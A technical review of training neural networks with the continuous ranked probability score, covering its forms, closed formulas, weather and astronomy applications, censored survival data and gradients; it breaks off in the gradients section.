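# Training neural networks with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS)

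## What the CRPS measures and how it became a training loss

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how well a probability forecast of a numerical quantity matches the observed value. Decision analysts developed it in the 1970s to pay human experts for honest probabilities, and meteorologists later used it to compare weather forecasts. Since about 2018 it has also served as a training loss for neural networks. The network outputs a probability distribution, the CRPS compares that distribution with the value in the training data, and gradient descent lowers the average score.

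The usual loss for training a network to predict a probability distribution is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which depends only on the probability density the network assigned to the observed value. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimizing either the NLL or the CRPS leads to the true distribution. Real networks only approximate that distribution, and the two losses can rank the same approximations differently.

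### Predictive distributions and scoring rules

A predictive distribution is the probability distribution that a model outputs for one unknown quantity, given the inputs. For tomorrow's noon temperature, it might be a normal distribution with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. Its cumulative distribution function (CDF), written F(x), gives the probability that the quantity is at most x, so F(20) = 0.5 and F(22) ≈ 0.84. The inverse of the CDF gives quantiles, so the 0.84 quantile of this forecast is about 22 °C. Other forecasts are lists of values, called ensembles, whose values are the ensemble members. Weather centres produce them by running a simulation many times from slightly different starting points, and a neural network can produce them by outputting samples. A list such as "1 and 3" represents a distribution with half its probability on each value. This distribution has a CDF,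 which rises in steps, but no density.

A scoring rule assigns a number to a predictive distribution and an outcome. In this report that number is a loss, so lower is better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses the opposite sign, so the forecaster maximises a reward. Most recent work has switched to losses, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

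A penalty that looks sensible can still reward dishonest forecasts. *Ensemble Verification II* (Leutbecher, 2016) gives an example. Let the penalty for a forecast probability of rain p be |p − o|, where o is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and let the true probability be 0.4. Forecasting 0.4 then gives an average penalty of 0.48, while forecasting 0 gives only 0.40. Squaring the penalty, which produces the Brier score, fixes this. The honest forecast now averages 0.24, and a forecast of 0 still averages 0.40.

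A scoring rule is proper if the true distribution minimizes its expected loss, and strictly proper if no other distribution does. The squared error of the predicted mean is proper but not strictly proper, because every distribution with the correct mean has the same expected loss. A network trained on squared error therefore learns nothing about the spread of the distribution.

The NLL is minus the logarithm of the predicted density at the outcome, −log f(y), and minimising its average over a training set is maximum likelihood estimation. For the temperature forecast above, it is 1.61 if the outcome is 20 °C, 2.11 at 22 °C and 14.1 at 30 °C. The logarithm is essential because, without it, a wrong forecast can score better than the true distribution. If the outcome follows a standard normal distribution and the reward is the density itself, forecasting that normal distribution gives an average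 reward of 0.28. A uniform forecast on [−0.5, 0.5] gives 0.38, even though most outcomes fall outside that interval. Gneiting and Raftery use this kind of example to show that the plain density is improper. Under the NLL, the same uniform forecast has an infinite expected loss.

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, point out that strict propriety guarantees honest forecasting only for someone who knows the true distribution for certain. It ensures that only the true distribution minimizes the expected loss, but it does not determine how the loss ranks other forecasts.

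### Calibration and sharpness

A forecast is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, frost should occur on about 30% of the nights with a 30% forecast of frost. The common check for full distributions uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the predicted CDF evaluated at the outcome. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005) describes a 48-hour pressure forecast for Hope Airport in British Columbia with a PIT value of 0.28, meaning that the observed pressure was at the 28th percentile of the forecast. Over many calibrated forecasts, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. The histogram is U-shaped if the forecasts are too narrow, because too many outcomes fall in the tails, and has a hump in the middle if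 they are too wide.

Coverage, a cruder check, is the share of outcomes that fall inside prediction intervals with a stated probability. If 90% intervals contain 80 of 100 outcomes, coverage is 80% and the forecasts are overconfident.

Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. At Hope Airport, the statistically corrected forecast had a two-thirds interval from 1007.3 to 1011.9 millibars. The range of the raw five-member ensemble, also nominally a two-thirds interval, was 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars. The corrected forecast is much sharper, but we can't tell from the widths alone whether it is also better calibrated.

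Forecasters of very different quality can produce flat or nearly flat PIT histograms, so a flat histogram is weak evidence of a good forecast. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 rounds. In each round they drew μ from a standard normal distribution, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues that second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Both get flat histograms. A third forecaster picks at random each round between shifting the true distribution up by half a unit, shifting it down by half a unit, and stretching its standard deviation by 30%. Its forecast is wrong in every round, yet its histogram is nearly flat. They recommend seeking the sharpest forecasts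 "subject to calibration". A strictly proper scoring rule can be used as a loss because it measures calibration and sharpness together in one number.

### Three forms of the CRPS

The CRPS is the integrated squared difference between the predicted CDF and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome y:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dx$$

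At each threshold x, the predicted CDF is a probability forecast for the yes-or-no event "the quantity is at most x", and the integrand is the Brier score of that forecast. The CRPS is the integral of these Brier scores over all thresholds.

If a forecast has members 1 and 3 and the outcome is 2, the predicted CDF is 0 below 1, 0.5 between 1 and 3, and 1 from 3 onward. It is 0.5 above the outcome's step function between 1 and 2, and 0.5 below it between 2 and 3. The squared difference is 0.25 over an interval of length 2, so the CRPS is 0.5.

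The square is easy to leave out when describing the CRPS. *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (2025), a technical memo from the European weather centre ECMWF, describes the score as the area between the two curves, although the memo's own formula includes the square. In this example, the area without the square is 1, whereas the CRPS is 0.5. In general, the area without the square equals the average distance from the forecast's members to the outcome, so a forecaster trying to minimise it does best by putting all the probability on the median.

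An equivalent expression, often called the energy form, uses two independent draws X and X′ from the predictive distribution:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,E|X-X'|$$

The expression is the average error minus half the average spread. In the example, both members are 1 away from the outcome, so the average error is 1. The four equally likely pairs (1,1), (1,3), (3,1) and (3,3) have distances 0, 2, 2 and 0, so the average spread is also 1. The CRPS is therefore 1 − ½ × 1 = 0.5, as before.

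Writing both terms as integrals over thresholds shows why the two forms agree. The error term equals the integral of F below the outcome and of 1 − F above it. Half the spread equals the integral of F(1 − F). Subtracting half the spread from the error term leaves the integral of F² below the outcome and of (1 − F)² above it, which is the original definition.

A model cannot get a low loss by making its spread enormous, a concern ECMWF's memo discusses. The energy form subtracts a term for spread, but making the spread enormous also increases the error term. Suppose the outcome is 1 or 3 with equal probability. The forecast "1 and 3" has an expected CRPS of 0.5, while a single value at 2 and the overly wide "0 and 4" each have an expected CRPS of 1.

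The remaining form works with quantiles. The pinball loss is an asymmetric absolute error whose expected value is lowest at a chosen quantile. At level τ it charges τ per unit when the outcome lies above the predicted quantile and 1 − τ per unit when it lies below. If a model predicts 10 as its 0.9 quantile, an outcome of 12 costs 1.8 and an outcome of 8 costs 0.2, which pushes the prediction up until only a tenth of outcomes exceed it. At τ = 0.5 the loss is half the absolute error, as Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, note, and its minimiser is the median. Writing ρ for the pinball loss, the CRPS is twice its integral over all levels:

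$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1\rho_\tau\bigl(y-F^{-1}(\tau)\bigr)\,d\tau$$

With members 1 and 3 and an outcome of 2, every quantile up to level one half is 1 and every higher one is 3. At levels up to one half, the outcome is 1 above the quantile, so the loss is τ, which integrates to 1/8. At higher levels, it is 1 below, so the loss is 1 − τ, which also integrates to 1/8. The CRPS is twice the sum of these integrals, or 0.5. Buchweitz and colleagues credit this form of the CRPS to Laio and Tamea (2007).

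The choice among the three forms depends mostly on what the network outputs. A network that outputs the parameters of a known distribution can often use a closed formula for the integral. One that outputs samples needs the energy form, and one that outputs quantiles needs the pinball form.

### What follows from the definition

Every term in the energy form is a distance, so the CRPS of a temperature forecast is in degrees. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every CRPS by 1.8, whereas it adds the same constant, log 1.8, to every NLL. As a result, if a training batch mixes quantities of very different size, the large ones dominate the average CRPS unless they are rescaled first.

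When the forecast is a single value, the spread term is zero and the CRPS becomes the absolute error. This allows a direct comparison between a model that outputs one number and one that outputs a distribution. In the example with outcome 2, a point forecast of 2.7 scores 0.7, which is worse than the two-member forecast, and a point forecast of 2.2 scores 0.2, which is better.

The CRPS does not require a forecast to have a density. Rainfall is the standard example, because a good forecast puts positive probability on exactly zero, and the NLL then needs a special construction. A model can also exploit the NLL when the data take only certain values, for instance after rounding, by putting a very tall, thin spike of density on each possible value. This lowers its NLL almost without limit. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem occurred in a 2005 machine learning competition on predictive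 uncertainty, and that scores based on the CDF avoid it.

The CRPS also depends on how far the forecast's probability lies from the outcome, whereas the NLL depends only on the density at the outcome. Two forecasts with the same density there have the same NLL, even if one places the rest of its probability close by and the other places it far away. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, called rules that ignore distance "somewhat deficient". José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability attached to a small interval around the true value should count, and showed that, under regularity conditions, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper rule with this property. Gneiting and Raftery answer that this "seems subject to debate" and that atmospheric scientists want credit for near misses. Neither position follows from the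 mathematics. Someone who will act on the forecast at a threshold, such as a flood level, has reason to care about distance, but it may not matter to someone testing competing scientific hypotheses.

One condition comes attached. The CRPS is strictly proper only among distributions with a finite mean. The reason shows up in the expected loss. Let G be the true CDF. At each threshold x the event "at most x" has true probability G(x), and the expected squared error of the stated probability F(x) is the variance of the event plus the squared error in the probability. Integrating over thresholds gives the identity that Dombry and Zaoui (2024), in *Distributional regression*, use for their short proof of strict propriety:

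$$E\,[\mathrm{CRPS}(F,Y)]=\int G(1-G)\,dx+\int (F-G)^2\,dx$$

The integral of G(1 − G) measures the spread of the true distribution G, and no forecast can reduce it. If G has no finite mean, this integral is infinite, so every forecast has infinite expected loss and minimizing that loss cannot favor one forecast over another.

The other integral is the excess loss of a wrong forecast over the true one, which statisticians call the divergence of the scoring rule. Training in effect minimises this divergence, averaged over the inputs. For the CRPS it is the Cramér distance, the integrated squared difference between the two CDFs. For the NLL it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under the truth of log(g/f), where g is the true density and f the predicted one. Two normal distributions with standard deviation 0.1 and means 1 apart have a Cramér distance of 0.89 and a Kullback–Leibler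 divergence of 50. If the means are 2 apart, the figures are 1.89 and 200. The Cramér distance grows linearly with the gap between the means once the distributions have separated, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows with the square of the gap. The Cramér distance is also symmetric, so forecasting F when G is true adds as much loss as forecasting G when F is true. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric, and it is infinite if the forecast gives zero density to a range where outcomes occur.

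The PIT histogram does not distinguish the ideal forecaster from the climatological one, but both losses do. The ideal forecaster has an average CRPS of 0.56 and an average NLL of 1.42, compared with 0.80 and 1.77 for the climatological forecaster.

### From paying experts to training networks

Matheson and Winkler wanted a payment scheme that would encourage an expert to state an honest distribution for a continuous quantity. In their construction, the experimenter first picks a threshold. The expert's stated CDF gives the probability that the quantity is at most this value, and a proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events determines the payment. An expert who does not know the threshold in advance should state their true belief at every point. The payment still depends heavily on the chosen threshold, so Matheson and Winkler integrated the score over all thresholds. With the quadratic rule,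 this gives the CRPS. With the logarithmic rule, the unweighted integral may not exist, which is one reason the quadratic rule became the standard choice. They also let the experimenter weight some thresholds more than others, a precursor of today's threshold-weighted CRPS.

The same report builds a separate family of rules from the "newsboy problem", in which a seller must order papers before knowing demand, by integrating payoffs over quantile levels. Matheson and Winkler described the two families as "completely different". The families do differ, but with equal weights the quadratic member of one and the newsboy member of the other, which is the pinball form, are the same score up to scaling and a term that no forecast can affect. Later papers cite the journal version, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (Matheson and Winkler, 1976), as the origin of the CRPS, though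 Gneiting still called the origins "unclear" in slides from 2004. A footnote in the 1973 report mentions that a researcher named Brown had reached an apparently equivalent rule by another route.

For decades few people could compute the CRPS conveniently, because there were no closed formulas and users had to integrate numerically. The energy form and a formula for the normal distribution removed that obstacle in the mid-2000s, and researchers began using the score to fit forecasts as well as grade them. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues worked with a five-member weather ensemble for the Pacific Northwest. Such ensembles are typically biased and too narrow, so the researchers replaced the raw ensemble with a normal distribution whose mean was a weighted sum of the members and whose variance was a linear function of the ensemble's variance. They chose the coefficients that minimised the average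 CRPS over the previous 40 days and compared the result with maximum likelihood.

| Fitted by | Quantity | CRPS | NLL | Coverage of the 66.7% interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Pressure (mb) | 1.394 | 2.327 | 68.1% | 4.92 |
| Minimum CRPS | Pressure (mb) | 1.393 | 2.326 | 65.9% | 4.71 |
| Maximum likelihood | Temperature | 1.615 | 2.490 | 72.7% | 5.92 |
| Minimum CRPS | Temperature | 1.606 | 2.487 | 68.6% | 5.43 |

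The two fits had almost the same scores, but for temperature the CRPS fit gave intervals that were 8% narrower, with coverage closer to the nominal two thirds. The CRPS fit also had a slightly better NLL on new data, which is surprising because maximum likelihood optimises NLL on the training data. The paper attributes this to a few extreme errors, which pull maximum likelihood towards distributions that are too wide. Data from one region in one spring are weak evidence for a general rule, but later comparisons took this pattern of similar scores and narrower intervals as their starting point.

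Gneiting and Raftery argued in a 2005 report, published as a journal article in 2007, that any strictly proper scoring rule can be used to fit a model's parameters. Under suitable conditions, the fitted parameters approach the true ones as data accumulate. Maximum likelihood is the special case that uses the logarithmic score. On this view, users can choose the rule that suits their problem.

Rasp and Lerch (2018) brought neural networks into the weather regression. They kept its predictive distribution and CRPS loss but replaced the linear equations for the distribution's parameters with a network. In 2024, Dombry and Zaoui found that this practice still lacked a sound theory. They proved that, for data with light tails, the gap between the fitted model's expected CRPS and the lowest its model family can reach shrinks at a rate of about one over the square root of the sample size. Their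 result covers both the weather regression and networks of this kind, provided that the parameters stay in a bounded range.

In 2026, weather forecasters still use CRPS training more than anyone else, both to correct the output of physical simulations and to train models that forecast the weather themselves. Researchers have also applied the loss to tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that take in a whole data table and predict a missing column. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) fine-tuned one such model, TabPFN, with the CRPS and several related scores, and found that the model trained on a given score often did not perform best on that score.

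## Networks that output the parameters of a distribution

The simplest way to train a network with the CRPS is to fix the shape of the predictive distribution and have the network output the distribution's parameters for each case. For a normal distribution, the network outputs only a mean and a standard deviation, and a short formula gives the CRPS. Researchers first used this design to make predictions for galaxies and weather stations, and they still use it in 2026.

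### From inputs to loss

The inputs for one case, such as a simulated forecast for one town, pass through the hidden layers as in any regression network. The last layer has two outputs. The first is the mean μ. The network applies an exponential or the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), to the second to get the standard deviation σ, which must be positive. The two functions nearly agree for very negative outputs but differ greatly for large positive ones. An output of 5 becomes a standard deviation of 148 under the exponential and 5.01 under softplus.

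Let z = (y − μ)/σ be the standardised residual, and let φ and Φ be the density and CDF of the standard normal distribution. The CRPS of the forecast is then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right]$$

The training program averages the CRPS over a batch of cases, differentiates the average with respect to every weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Apart from the loss, this is the same as ordinary training.

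For a forecast with mean 20 and standard deviation 2, and an outcome of 23, the standardised residual is 1.5, with Φ(1.5) = 0.933 and φ(1.5) = 0.130. The bracketed term is 1.300 + 0.259 − 0.564 = 0.994 (before rounding), so the CRPS is 2 × 0.994 = 1.99. The NLL of the same forecast is 2.74.

The training data contain only outcomes, not correct standard deviations, but the network can learn σ because the loss depends on it. With a standard deviation of 4, the loss for the outcome of 23 would have been only 1.79, but the loss for an outcome of 20 would have been 0.93 instead of 0.47. Over many similar cases, the best σ balances the lower loss on outcomes far from the mean against the higher loss on outcomes near it.

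The formula is valid only for positive σ. Changing the sign of σ changes the sign of the whole expression, so if σ became negative during training, the loss could keep falling without limit as σ became more negative.

The formula follows from the energy form, the average error minus half the average spread. Both terms are averages of the absolute value of a normal variable. If such a variable has mean m and standard deviation s, the average is

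$$A(m,s)=m\,\bigl(2\Phi(m/s)-1\bigr)+2s\,\varphi(m/s)$$

The difference between the outcome and a draw from the forecast is normal with mean y − μ and standard deviation σ, so the error term is A(y − μ, σ), or 3.12 in the example. The difference between two independent draws has mean 0 and standard deviation √2σ, so the spread term is 2σ/√π, or 2.26. The CRPS is the error term minus half the spread term, or 3.12 − 1.13 = 1.99.

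### Other shapes, and shapes without a formula

Temperature errors are close to normal, but wind speed cannot fall below zero and rainfall is often exactly zero, so the normal distribution suits them less well. Statisticians have derived CRPS formulas for dozens of other families. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2017) documents an R package that includes many of these formulas.

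| Family | Typical use | Ingredients of the CRPS formula |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated normal | Wind speed | Normal density and CDF |
| Log-normal | Wind speed, survival times | Normal CDF |
| Logistic | Errors with somewhat heavier tails | Logarithms only |
| Student's t | Errors with occasional large outliers | Density and CDF of the t distribution, beta function |
| Gaussian mixture | Several separate plausible values | One normal term per component and per pair |
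| Censored, shifted gamma | Rainfall | Gamma CDF, beta function |
| Generalised extreme value | Maxima, such as peak gusts | Incomplete gamma function |

The logistic case is the easiest to derive. Splitting the integral at the outcome y and substituting the CDF for x gives s[−log F(y) − log(1 − F(y)) − 1], where s is the scale. With the same mean, standard deviation and outcome as before, the CRPS is 2.04. For Student's t and the generalised extreme value distribution, the CRPS is finite only when the mean is finite, so a network that outputs the tail parameter must restrict it to values that meet this condition. The software must also differentiate the special functions in their formulas, which not every library can do for every parameter.

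For a Gaussian mixture with weights w, the energy form needs A once for each component and once for each pair of components:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sum_i w_i\,A(y-\mu_i,\sigma_i)-\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}w_iw_j\,A\!\left(\mu_i-\mu_j,\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}\right)$$

Suppose a forecast is an equal mixture of two normal distributions, with means 1 and 2 and standard deviations of 0.1. If the outcome is 1, the forecast's CRPS is 0.26. A single normal distribution with the same overall mean and standard deviation scores 0.30, although it puts most of its probability between the two peaks. The two forecasts differ much more in NLL, which is −0.69 for the mixture and 0.73 for the single normal.

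Researchers are still deriving closed-form CRPS formulas for more distributions. LeDuc (2026), in *The Continuous Rank Probability Score of a Generalized Beta-Prime Distribution*, derived one for a family that includes the Singh–Maddala and Dagum distributions, which economists fit to incomes. Other useful distributions have no closed-form CRPS. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (Baran and Lerch, 2016) lists several mixtures used in weather forecasting, and *Mixture distributions for probabilistic forecasts of disease outbreaks* (2023) gives the mixture of a truncated normal and a truncated log-normal as an example. The density of such a mixture is easy to write down, so the modeller can still use maximum likelihood. To use the CRPS instead, the modeller can draw samples and apply the energy form, or integrate numerically.

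Numerical integration replaces the integral with a sum over a grid of thresholds. In *Countdown Regression*, Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018) typically use 32 steps of the trapezoid rule and let the software differentiate through the sum. Each training case then needs dozens of evaluations of the CDF instead of a few, all kept in memory for the backward pass. This is manageable for a small output layer on a large network. Avati and colleagues add that the approximation is itself a proper scoring rule, because it is a weighted sum of Brier scores. That argument assumes a fixed grid, so it does not quite apply to theirs, which stretches or shrinks with the outcome, though the discrepancy vanishes as the steps get finer.

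### Temperature at German weather stations

Most later weather work builds on an experiment in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts* (Rasp and Lerch, 2018). Rasp and Lerch corrected 48-hour temperature forecasts from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble at 537 German stations. They trained once on 2015 alone (about 181,000 cases) and once on 2007–2015 (about 1.6 million), and tested on 2016 (182,218 cases).

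For each case they reduced the ensemble to the mean and standard deviation of each of 18 variables, including temperature, cloud cover, radiation and soil moisture. They added the station's position and altitude, and the altitude of the simulation's grid cell, which can differ considerably from the station's. The best network had one hidden layer between these inputs and the two outputs, and adding more layers did not help.

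Rasp and Lerch used the same network for all the stations. To account for differences between stations, they gave each one an embedding, a pair of numbers that the network receives as extra inputs and that training adjusts along with the weights. A station in a cold hollow can get different numbers from one on a nearby slope, without anyone specifying what the numbers mean. For each design, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and averaged the predicted parameters.

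The networks were compared with the linear ensemble regression of Gneiting and colleagues, fitted either to all stations together or to each one separately. A third version of the regression used boosting to add the most useful extra variables one at a time. The networks were also compared with a quantile regression forest, which averages many decision trees and builds its forecast from past observations in similar conditions.

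| Model | CRPS (°C), trained on 2015 | CRPS (°C), trained on 2007–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Regression, all stations together | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Regression, each station separately | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Regression with boosting | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Linear network, temperature inputs only | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| … with embeddings | 0.91 | 0.91 |
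| … with the other variables | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| … with both | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Hidden layer, other variables | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Hidden layer, other variables and embeddings | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The linear network with temperature inputs is almost the same model as the regression for all stations, and it scores almost the same. The improvement comes from the embeddings, the extra variables and the hidden layer, which helps most when it can combine the embeddings with the extra variables. The table gives no evidence that the CRPS is a better loss than the NLL, because it includes no network trained on the NLL. Rasp and Lerch fitted the strongest competing model, the boosted regression, by maximum likelihood, and its score was within 0.02 °C of the best network's.

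The average differences between models were small but consistent at most stations. With the longer training period, the best network had the lowest CRPS of all models at 73.5% of stations. It was significantly better than the boosted regression at 30% of stations and significantly worse at 2% or fewer. On the coast and offshore, the older methods often did better, perhaps because models fitted to a single station capture unusual local errors more easily.

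The network also corrected the ensemble's overconfidence, raising the ratio of spread to error from 0.51 to 0.95. The raw spread correlated only weakly (0.15) with the size of the error on a given day, and the correction mostly added spread. Rasp and Lerch also tried predicting a probability for each of many temperature bins instead of assuming a normal distribution, but these first attempts were only about as good as the raw ensemble.

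Training all ten copies of the best network took 16 minutes on one GPU. The boosted regression took 48 minutes and the forest about seven hours, both on a laptop, so the times are not directly comparable.

### Distances to galaxies

Rasp and Lerch credit the idea to a meeting with the astronomer Kai Polsterer. They knew of only one earlier neural network with a CRPS loss, which D'Isanto and Polsterer (2017) built to estimate redshifts in *Photometric redshift estimation via deep learning*. A redshift measures how far the expansion of the universe has stretched an object's light, and astronomers use it to infer distance. Measuring it accurately requires a detailed spectrum, which is slow to record. Images through a few colour filters are much faster to take, but two very different redshifts can produce nearly the same colours.

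A single normal distribution cannot represent a prediction of "about 0.7 or about 2", so D'Isanto and Polsterer used a mixture density network, which outputs the parameters of a mixture. Their network had 15 outputs for five normal components: five means, five standard deviations and five weights. An exponential made the standard deviations positive, and a softmax made the weights positive and sum to one. They computed the loss with the closed formula for mixtures.

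The data came from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey and consisted of 200,000 galaxies, about 185,000 quasars (very bright, mostly distant galactic cores) and 200,000 stars, with the stars' redshift set to zero. One version of the network took 15 brightness and colour measurements as inputs. Another took small images in five filters and the differences between each pair of filters, and used convolutional layers to extract features. A random forest was a further comparison.

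| Test objects | Random forest | Mixture network on measurements | Mixture network on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| Quasars | 0.187 | 0.190 | 0.167 |
| All three types mixed | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.120 |

Using images instead of measurements did not improve the results for galaxies, but it lowered the CRPS by 12% for quasars and by 20% for the mixed set, where the network first had to distinguish faint stars from distant quasars. However, the image network's forecasts for the mixed set were too wide. D'Isanto and Polsterer attribute this to the stars, which need an extremely narrow distribution at exactly zero, while all the other objects need a broad one.

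Unlike Rasp and Lerch, they compared the losses directly, training the network on measurements from the quasar data with each loss. Each version scored better on the loss it was trained with. With the CRPS, the PIT histogram was nearly flat after 500 passes through the data. With the NLL, it was worse and had deteriorated again by 10,000 passes. The late deterioration may just be overfitting, which stopping earlier would have avoided. This single comparison on one dataset is weak evidence for preferring the CRPS in general.

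### Later versions

The weather network became a standard benchmark under the name distributional regression network. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (Schulz and Lerch, 2021) kept the basic architecture and the ten copies, enlarged the station embeddings, and compared three forms of output on the same network. Leaving out the ensemble standard deviations of the weather inputs improved the forecasts.

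Other successors added spatial information, because a summary at one station leaves out the surrounding weather pattern. *Convolutional autoencoders for spatially-informed ensemble post-processing* (2022) describes networks that compress whole forecast maps into a few numbers, used as additional inputs. *Using Proper Scoring Rules for training Neural Networks* (Polsterer, 2020) had already reported a CRPS of 0.76 with this approach on the German temperature data, compared with 0.78 for Rasp and Lerch. Graph neural networks, which pass information between stations, came next. The original network was still a "highly competitive" benchmark in *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024).

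More recent work mostly keeps the parametric output and changes the loss or the surrounding network. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, adapt the loss to extreme winds, and *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) addresses the width of the forecasts. In astronomy, *Enhancing Photometric Redshift Estimation for LSST with a Hybrid LSTM-Mixture Density Network* (2026) combines the mixture output with a recurrent network.

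### Outcomes that are only partly known

In medicine, the exact outcome is often unknown. If a patient was last seen alive five years after diagnosis, we know only that the survival time is at least five years. Such an outcome is called right-censored. The ordinary CRPS needs the exact value, so Avati and colleagues proposed a Survival-CRPS for these cases.

For a patient who died at time y, it is the ordinary CRPS, the integral of F² before y plus the integral of (1 − F)² after it. For a patient censored at time y, they drop the second integral:

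$$\int_0^y F(t)^2\,dt$$

The loss then penalizes any probability of death that the model placed before the last visit, but does not depend on how the model distributed the rest. Another version, for interval censoring, adds back the part of the second integral beyond age 120, by which everyone has presumably died.

Avati and colleagues tested the score on two sets of hospital records. STARR covers about 3 million patients, 2.6% of whom had a recorded death, and MIMIC-III contains 51,015 hospital admissions, of which 70.1% are censored. The networks output the two parameters of a log-normal distribution. For each dataset, only the loss changed. In the table, a calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and the relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

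| Data | Loss | Calibration slope | Relative spread | Average probability of living past 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARR | Likelihood | 1.125 | 18.42 | 75.4% |
| STARR | Likelihood, with age limit | 1.139 | 0.911 | 4.5% |
| STARR | Survival-CRPS | 1.003 | 0.332 | 1.5% |
| STARR | Survival-CRPS, with age limit | 0.959 | 0.301 | 0.5% |
| MIMIC-III | Likelihood | 0.945 | 2.218 | 1.2% |
| MIMIC-III | Likelihood, with age limit | 0.933 | 1.763 | 0.7% |
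| MIMIC-III | Survival-CRPS | 0.951 | 1.797 | 0.1% |
| MIMIC-III | Survival-CRPS, with age limit | 0.938 | 1.647 | 0.1% |

Plain likelihood training failed badly on STARR. Because there were so few deaths, the network could lower its loss by predicting that nearly everyone would die in the distant future. Adding the age limit fixed most of this problem while keeping likelihood as the scoring rule. The Survival-CRPS still gave forecasts about a third as wide as those from likelihood with the age limit, and its calibration slope was better. On MIMIC-III, where deaths are more common, the gap was small.

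Some of that sharpness may be an artefact, because the Survival-CRPS is not proper. Avati and colleagues claimed it was, arguing that it is a special case of the threshold-weighted CRPS. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the weighting Avati and colleagues named does not produce the Survival-CRPS, and proved that a false distribution can get a better expected score than the true one.

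Stopping the CRPS integral at the censoring time for survivors can make a false forecast score better than the true distribution. In a study that ends after exactly five years, with 30% of patients dead by then, the forecast probability of death by year six does not affect the survivors' scores, because their integral stops at year five. It does affect the scores of the patients who died, which are lowest when the probability is 1. If the true probability is 35%, forecasting it adds 0.3 × 0.65² ≈ 0.13 per year to the average loss, while forecasting that every remaining patient dies just after year five adds nothing. In one simulated example from Rindt and colleagues, the true distribution scored 3.884 and a false one 1.646, where lower is better. The censored likelihood ranked the two correctly, and Rindt and colleagues proved that it is proper.

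This bias shifts forecasts towards earlier death, which also makes them narrower. The calibration check in *Countdown Regression* excludes censored patients for times after their last visit, so the check is weakest where the bias acts. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the extra sharpness comes from the bias.

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, corrected the score by ending the second integral for an observed death at time c, when the study would have stopped following the patient. In the five-year example, the score then excludes year six for everyone, which removes the incentive to predict early deaths. Often c is unknown for patients who died, because they might have left the study at any later date. In that case, the corrected score multiplies (1 − F)² at each time after the death by the probability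 that the patient would still have been under observation, given that they were under observation when they died.

That probability must come from a separate model of when patients drop out. The proof assumes that, among patients with the same inputs, dropping out is unrelated to survival. Even then, the score can only identify the distribution up to the longest possible follow-up, and the network's predictions beyond that point depend on the chosen family of distributions.

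## What the gradients do

Gradient descent uses only the derivatives of a loss. The NLL and the CRPS lead to the same forecast if the network can match the true distribution, but their derivatives are very different before it does. The two losses can therefore produce different forecasts when training stops early or the network can't fit every case.

### The pull of a single outcome

Up to a constant, the NLL of a normal forecast is log σ + z²/2, where z = (y − μ)/σ is the standardised residual. Its derivatives are

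$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{NLL}}{\partial\mu}=-\frac{z}{\sigma},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{NLL}}{\partial\sigma}=\frac{1-z^2}{\sigma}$$

The CRPS is σ times a function of z, the bracketed term in the closed formula. Call that function g. Its derivative g′(z) is 2Φ(z) − 1, because the terms containing φ cancel. The chain rule then gives −g′(z) for the mean and g(z) − z g′(z) for the standard deviation:

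$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CRPS}}{\partial\mu}=1-2\Phi(z),\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CRPS}}{\partial\sigma}=2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

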